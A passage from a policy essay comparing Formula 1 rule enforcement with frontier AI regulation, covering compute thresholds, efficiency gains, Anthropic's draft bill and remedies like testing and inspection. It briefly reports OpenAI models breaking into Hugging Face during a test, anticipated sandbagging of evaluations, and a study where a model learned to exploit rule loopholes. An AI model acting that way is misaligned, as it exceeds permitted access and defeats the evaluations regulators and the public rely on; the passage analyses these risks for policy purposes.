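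Becker's bill would give an agency more freedom than the early version of SB 53 would have given the Attorney General. The current Attorney General is sponsoring the bill, fifteen months after lawmakers removed that power from SB 53. The bill alone would not fix SB 53, because its quarterly review would cover the self-improvement limits and leave that law's training threshold unchanged.

### What a delay costs

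The cost of leaving a threshold unchanged depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *a* each year. After *t* years, a model trained with *T* operations can do what once required

T × a^t

operations. If *a* is 3 and nobody changes a threshold of 10²⁶ for two years, a developer can stay just under it with a model that would once have taken 9 × 10²⁶.

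In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This makes *a*, the factor by which the required compute falls each year, about 2.8, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. Pistillo and colleagues cite a halving time of nine months, which gives 2.5.

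| Time without a change | a = 1.8 | a = 2.8 | a = 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 years | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 years | 1.0 × 10²⁷ | 6.1 × 10²⁷ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ |

Each entry is the compute that a model at the 10²⁶ threshold would have needed when the threshold was set. The three-month row is about the time a regulation takes, and that delay is tolerable even on the fastest estimate of progress. After four years, the average for the federal rules in the 2009 review, the threshold has lost most of its original meaning on all three estimates.

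The true value of *a* in late 2026 could lie outside this range. Ho and colleagues measured how well models released up to 2023 predicted text, so their estimate leaves out most of what developers have since gained from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, though larger training runs may explain part of that. However, Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain appears only at large scale. If so, small models have improved more slowly than the average suggests, and a very low threshold would be less urgent.

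Ho and colleagues' range implies that a model trained now with between 6 × 10²³ and 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ when Biden signed his order. The EU's threshold falls between those two figures.

The formula doesn't show where the threshold should be. Lawmakers chose 10²⁶ before anyone had released a model that large, and some of the abilities they worried about may have turned out to be harmless or easy to guard against. If so, a regulator could reasonably exempt the weaker models. But a fixed threshold exempts them automatically, whether or not anyone has checked that they are safe.

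### The dispute over 10²⁵

Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking federal and state lawmakers to adopt its Advanced AI Framework, which recommends a compute threshold of 10²⁵. A confidential draft bill based on the framework leaked in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine frontier models and the companies that make them. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

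Anthropic argues for the lower threshold, 10²⁵, mostly on grounds of efficiency, since some of its own models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier. That would also match the threshold companies already face in Europe.

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, replied within days of the leak. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes, he reasoned that large companies can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than small ones.

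The price of computing gives some support to Sacks's concern about small companies. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A run of 10²⁶ would cost about $140 million. The price of reaching either threshold will fall as chips improve, which is presumably why he wrote "eventually".

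The lower threshold could also affect start-ups that only adapt other companies' models. If a law counts the original developer's compute, as Curl thinks SB 53 probably does, then a firm that fine-tunes Meta's Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would become a frontier developer under the lower threshold. Lawmakers could avoid this by stating that only a company's own compute counts, but this would leave a gap for companies that share the work.

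A small company's compliance costs depend on the law's duties as well as its compute threshold. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Lowering that law's compute threshold would add little paperwork for such a firm. Periodic outside evaluations, as in Anthropic's draft, would cost far more, so Sacks's objection to them is much stronger unless a revenue test exempts small companies.

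Sacks and Anthropic also partly disagree about the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to cover only the industry's leaders should rise as they use more compute, but one meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient. California's instructions to its Department of Technology fit the first purpose because they refer to "the frontier" and not to a level of risk, but the law's reporting duties are about catastrophic harm.

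Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about a different provision of Anthropic's draft bill. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The advocates said this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise the bill (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Lowering a threshold brings more models under a law, but that does little good if officials can't act on what they find.

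Even if Anthropic wins the argument, the effect of a single reduction will not last long. With *a* at 2.8, efficiency gains cancel a tenfold cut in about two and a quarter years, or between 1.4 and 3.9 years across the plausible range. If California moved to 10²⁵ on 1 January 2028, developers would by then need about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ in October 2023. Even on the slowest estimate they would need less than 10²⁵, so the new threshold would already be too high to restore the original threshold's coverage.

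## Which of racing's remedies would work for AI?

Racing's practices of testing under operating conditions, reserving the power to add tests, and inspecting would work for AI with some changes. A stated purpose and advance rulings would help a little, and complaints by rivals would probably catch less than they do in racing. But all six remedies apply only to what the rules already cover, so none would extend the rules to the Claude models below California's threshold. The best remedy for that is to cover companies instead of individual models, an idea that comes from AI policy.

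### Testing under operating conditions

In AI law, this would mean testing a product as customers use it, with its tools, its memory and the largest amount of inference compute on offer. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives an example of what a test of a single model can miss. A company has a very capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but together they could be dangerous.

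Regulators could also keep testing AI systems after release. Under the FIA's technical regulations (2026), teams must put contrasting markers on their bodywork and may have to carry extra cameras in practice sessions, so that officials can see how a wing moves at speed. An AI regulator could similarly examine samples of what deployed agents do, although this would raise privacy problems for customers. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a study which found that far more attention and money still go to assessment before release than to performance afterwards.

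A realistic test can also do harm. OpenAI's models were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. A stricter sandbox would make such a test safer but less realistic.

### A reserved power to add tests

The FIA can introduce a new load test for any bodywork it suspects of moving. Similarly, an AI law could let an agency order a new evaluation of any covered model it suspects has a dangerous ability, without waiting months for the law to be amended. The European Commission already has part of this power. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and request access to them, including their source code. Developers would find it harder to plan a release around tests they couldn't foresee, so the law should set a deadline for the agency to finish each evaluation.

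A new test is useful only if it helps enforce a rule, as the FIA's load tests help enforce the rigidity requirement. California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a state official who found a dangerous ability with a new test would have no limit to enforce. Lawmakers would first have to forbid something, such as releasing a model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and companies would then argue about what counts as substantial help.

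### A stated purpose

An AI law could state that it aims to cover the most capable models, however their developers trained them, and tell courts to interpret unclear terms to fit that aim. This would add almost no burden, and it could help a court decide, for example, whether two companies that each did half the training count as one developer. But it could not bring a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations under a rule that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶, just as the purpose of Formula 1's bodywork rules could not override their clear text in the double diffuser case.

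A rule's purposes can also conflict with each other. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act aims both to promote innovation and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could cite the first aim while a regulator cites the second, much as Formula 1 teams can appeal to either innovation or fairness.

Yew and colleagues also worry that companies will present commercial work as research, because the Act exempts models developed solely for science. They compare this with Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. In 2014 the International Court of Justice looked past the label "research", examined how an earlier Japanese programme worked, and ruled that it was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan redesigned the programme and returned to the Antarctic the following year. In 2019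 it left the whaling commission, which the court could not prevent.

### Confidential rulings in advance

A Formula 1 team that asks the FIA about a new design must describe it fully, explain how it will make the car faster and say what further developments it might lead to. An AI developer could describe a planned training run in the same way and ask, for example, whether the compute used to train a teacher model counts towards its student's total. The developer would get an answer before spending money on the run, and the regulator would learn about new techniques early. The regulator would need staff who could understand the plans, as well as secure systems to protect them.

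Developers could also use rulings to find out exactly how close to the legal limit they may go. If the answers stayed secret, nobody else would know how the law applied in practice. The US tax authority publishes its private rulings with the taxpayer's identity removed. Hiding the developer's identity would be harder in AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so rivals might guess who had asked.

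If the FIA permits a new technology that its regulations don't cover, the permission lasts only until the end of that championship, and the F1 Commission then reviews it. A similar rule could be useful for AI, with rulings expiring after a year. Developers who knew this from the start would have little reason to complain if the regulator later changed its mind.

### Complaints by rivals

Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026) says that teams and drivers "do not hesitate to report on each other". AI companies can buy and test each other's released products, but they can't watch a rival's training run or count its operations.

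Other people are better placed to complain. Employees know what happened during training, cloud companies know who rented their chips, and victims know that something attacked them, as Hugging Face knew in July. The AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain about its provider, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers. A law could give victims and cloud companies a similar right to demand an investigation.

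AI companies can also use complaints to delay a competitor's launch, and a deposit as small as Formula 1's would not deter a large company from doing so. Rivals have no reason to report a practice they all use. If every leading developer benefits when a law leaves out synthetic data, none is likely to object.

### Inspection of the product

Under the FIA's regulations, teams must satisfy the FIA that their cars comply. Officials must be able to confirm that a car's design is legal by physically inspecting it, and a team can't normally rely on a software check to show that a mechanical part is legal.

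Inspectors can't tell from a finished AI model how much compute went into it, so they would also have to check training logs, chip records and invoices. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, President Biden's order assumed that cloud companies could identify and report large training runs. They could not do this for a developer that uses its own data centres.

Inspectors would also need to know what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that if developers are allowed to leave out repeated work and discarded branches of training, they can hide substantial parts of the process from regulators. A total that counts everything is harder to manipulate, though it includes failures that added nothing to the model.

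The duty to satisfy the regulator would work well for AI. A law could require developers to keep records from which an outsider could reproduce a model's total training compute, and presume that the model is above the threshold if its developer can't produce those records. This would help with another tactic that Yew and colleagues foresee, in which a developer spreads training over so many devices that it has a plausible excuse for not knowing the total.

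Inspection puts trade secrets at risk, and anyone given access to a model's parameters could leak them. California has so far chosen a lighter approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives government bodies power to check their claims.

### General anti-avoidance rules

Under a general anti-avoidance rule, tax authorities can cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement that follows the law's wording but defeats its purpose. Britain's version, from 2013, applies when nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. The tax authority must normally ask an independent panel for its opinion before applying the rule. In the United States, to keep its tax advantage, a transaction must change the taxpayer's position in some meaningful way apart from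 tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax.

The EU's Digital Markets Act prohibits large online platforms from splitting up their services to stay below its numerical thresholds. An AI law could likewise prohibit developers from dividing a training run, a model or a company to stay below a compute threshold. That rule would apply to two affiliates that each did half the training.

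An anti-avoidance clause would not catch the Claude models, whose low compute totals seem to come from efficient training rather than avoidance. The American test would be especially weak here, because almost any method that saves compute also saves money, and the developer could cite that as the purpose. The clause would work best against steps with no engineering reason, such as moving half a training run to a shell company.

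### Several triggers, or two stages

Lawmakers can write a rule with several triggers so that it applies only when all of them are met, or when any one is. America's 2022 chip rule required all of them, so Nvidia could escape it by slowing only the links between chips. If one trigger had been enough, Nvidia would have had to cut arithmetic speed too.

Suppose a law has three triggers. Each alone misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly covers 5% of harmless ones, and the errors are independent. A law that requires all three triggers would miss 49% of the dangerous models. A law that requires any one of them would miss only 0.8%, but would cover 14% of the harmless ones. In practice the errors overlap, because an efficient developer uses less compute and also spends less money, so adding triggers would help less than in this example.

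Another approach uses compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which duties apply. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI, 2025) called compute "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement. Lawmakers could then set a low threshold, because a start-up just above 10²⁵ would have to test its model for the regulator but would escape the heavier duties if the model proved harmless.

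Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous abilities trigger the law, developers have a reason not to look for them. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to choose tests that make a model look weak, or to train it to do badly on purpose. Someone other than the developer would therefore have to choose and run the tests.

The first stage can still miss a model. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as a filter and describes it as relatively hard to circumvent, because a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model. That is true when the training method stays the same, but methods have improved a great deal since 2024.

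### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with banking. A regulator can approve a drug once, because drugs don't usually become riskier after they leave the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

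Once a company is covered, so are all its models, including small ones like OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding when it was released in 2024. The law can also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as poor screening of staff or the theft of a secret training method. Nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model, because the company can report at regular intervals on any new abilities it has found.

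California could get much of this benefit without changing its compute threshold. If SB 53 required a transparency report for every general-purpose model that a frontier developer releases, a company that had trained one model above the threshold, as Anthropic probably has, would have to report on all its later ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixed design a sensible intermediate step. If the law covered companies that met either the compute threshold or their spending test, it would also include an equally capable company that had never trained a model above 10²⁶ operations.

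A company could try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that any attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. Companies would probably dispute what counts as research spending, as teams have under Formula 1's cost cap, but these disputes would matter only for companies whose spending is close to $1 billion.

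Small companies are a more serious problem. At $2 a chip-hour, the final training of DeepSeek's V3 would have cost about $5.6 million, not counting research, salaries and earlier attempts. If dangerous abilities spread to developers with modest budgets, a spending test will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer, beyond strengthening the systems that these developers' models might attack. A regulator could cover part of the gap if it had the power to designate individual models, as the European Commission does.

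### Are vague standards too unpredictable?

Several of these remedies depend on words such as "reasonable" and "suspected". A company can't be sure in advance how an official will apply them, and a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes. Racing teams have agreed to the FIA's rules, so the FIA can prohibit anything it suspects of circumventing its wing tests, but American courts can strike down a penalty if the law gave no fair warning of what it prohibited.

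Exact rules have the opposite problem. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) suggests that if a computer can check a rule, companies can also see exactly where the boundary is, and that when regulators move it, companies may look for ways around the new one. This is only a hypothesis, but Nvidia's successive chips for China fit it well. Frequent changes also make the law less predictable. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its 10²⁵ threshold, which tens of models were about to pass. The Commission had not committed to doing so.

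*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues for relying on the general principles of the common law because they are more adaptable than special rules for each technology. In a negligence case, for instance, a court can decide whether a company took reasonable care without a FLOP count, but it usually does so after somebody has been hurt.

The objection is much stronger against fines than against new duties. If an official wrongly decides that a model is dangerous enough to need testing, the developer loses some time and money and can appeal. But if the official fines the developer for not foreseeing that decision, the developer is punished for breaking a rule it could not have known. A law could therefore use a broad standard to decide who must comply from now on, and exact rules to decide who is penalised for past conduct. An outside panel like Britain's would limit favouritism in both cases.

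### How far does the comparison hold?

| | Formula 1 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | One for the whole championship | The EU and several American states, with no federal law specific to frontier AI |
| Who must comply | 11 teams and their engine makers, by agreement | Developers in several countries, under different laws |
| Inspection | Officials can seize and measure a car | Companies hold the models and most of the records |
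| Rivals | Watch every race | See released products, but not training or internal use |
| Rule changes | A new season every year | No common timetable |
| After a mistake | There is another race | Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |

The nearest thing to an FIA for AI would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind its members by law. According to Lawfare, the American executive branch is considering one. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body could change its tests quickly. Critics fear that the industry would control it. This can happen under the FIA's rules, which require engine makers to approve any substantial change to the engine regulations.

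An American body also couldn't bind Chinese developers, whose models anyone can download. A team that rejects the FIA's authority can't race in Formula 1, but a developer can reject one country's rules and still reach users there over the internet.

Chatham House's comparison with financial regulation has similar limits. The think tank suggests that financial regulators could learn from Formula 1 to impose penalties faster, allow fewer grounds for appeal and block some kinds of innovation. It concedes that these regulators might blame their caution on international competition, lobbying and a lack of resources, all of which AI regulators face. It also describes Formula 1's investigations as usually quick, which is fair for routine checks at a race but not for the disputes over the double diffuser or Ferrari's engine.

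Racing's evidence on safety is more relevant. Twelve drivers died in races between 1970 and 1999, and only one has died in a race since 2000. Better rules were partly responsible, and the FIA regulates safety differently from speed. A car's survival cell, the structure around the driver, must pass impact tests before the car can race. Stewards can exclude a dangerous car immediately, and safety changes can take effect without notice.

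Most of racing's loopholes concern speed, so the FIA can allow a device, watch it and ban it the next year. Regulators can treat many AI problems the same way when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can change or withdraw the model within hours. They can't rely on this once the company has published the parameters or a thief has copied them. For abilities that could kill many people, the crash test is a better precedent than the wing test, and a reserved power to add tests is useful only if the regulator can use it before release. Testing before release would delay some harmless models.

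### Will AI find the loopholes first?

A further objection to every remedy here, which emerged in 2026, is that AI systems may find loopholes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can close them. Companies can adopt new tools more quickly than governments, and lawmakers usually publish a bill months before it takes effect, which gives companies time to search it for gaps. They need to find only one, and AI makes the search easier.

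The main evidence comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 32 sets of real rules that people had exploited, removed the later amendments, and turned each set into a simulation with a score. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small downloadable model, to write plans that scored well, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule against it and continued.

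The model rediscovered loopholes behind 61.25% of the missing amendments. In one simulation, it had to find a traveller the cheapest flights. Its plan included hidden-city ticketing (booking a longer journey and getting off at the connection) with only hand luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final destination. That plan alone matched nine of the airline's ten amendments.

The result is less dramatic than it first looks. Without the extra training, the model reached 53.75% when the researchers sampled many answers. In 20 simulations set in invented worlds, sampling beat training, 60.6% to 52.1%. Some of the real loopholes may also have been in the model's original training data, since hidden-city ticketing is well known. But Liu and colleagues did not test the leading private models, which would probably do better.

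In five simulations that ran for 100 rounds, adding rules did not stop the model from finding new loopholes. The model often adjusted the same trick to fit the new wording. But most of the best scores came early, which suggests that the later loopholes were worth less.

Tax law provides an example outside a simulation. In *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reported that OpenAI's o1 had devised a novel tax strategy, which they believe is the first from an AI model to be publicly disclosed. They had predicted this in 2022 in *Shelter Check*, which warned of a "huge, silent hit to the treasury" if accounting and law firms developed the technology before the government did. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that exposed a loophole, but reports that language models were not yet good enough at turning legal rules into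 a form the prototype could use.

The argument is stronger for tax than for frontier AI. Millions of taxpayers can't afford a specialist adviser, and cheap AI advice could change how they behave. The few companies that train frontier models can already pay for excellent lawyers. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act in 2025, although the law was still new.

Governments can also look for loopholes before a rule takes effect. Liu and colleagues propose using AI to do this, with human experts checking what it finds. A legislature could spend a few weeks on this for each draft. Such a search might well have revealed that SB 53 seems to miss a model whose training is shared between two companies. Finding a gap doesn't close it, though, and in California closing this one would take a new law.

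AI may weaken compute thresholds more by finding better training methods than by finding loopholes, because those methods let developers build stronger models below the threshold without a loophole.
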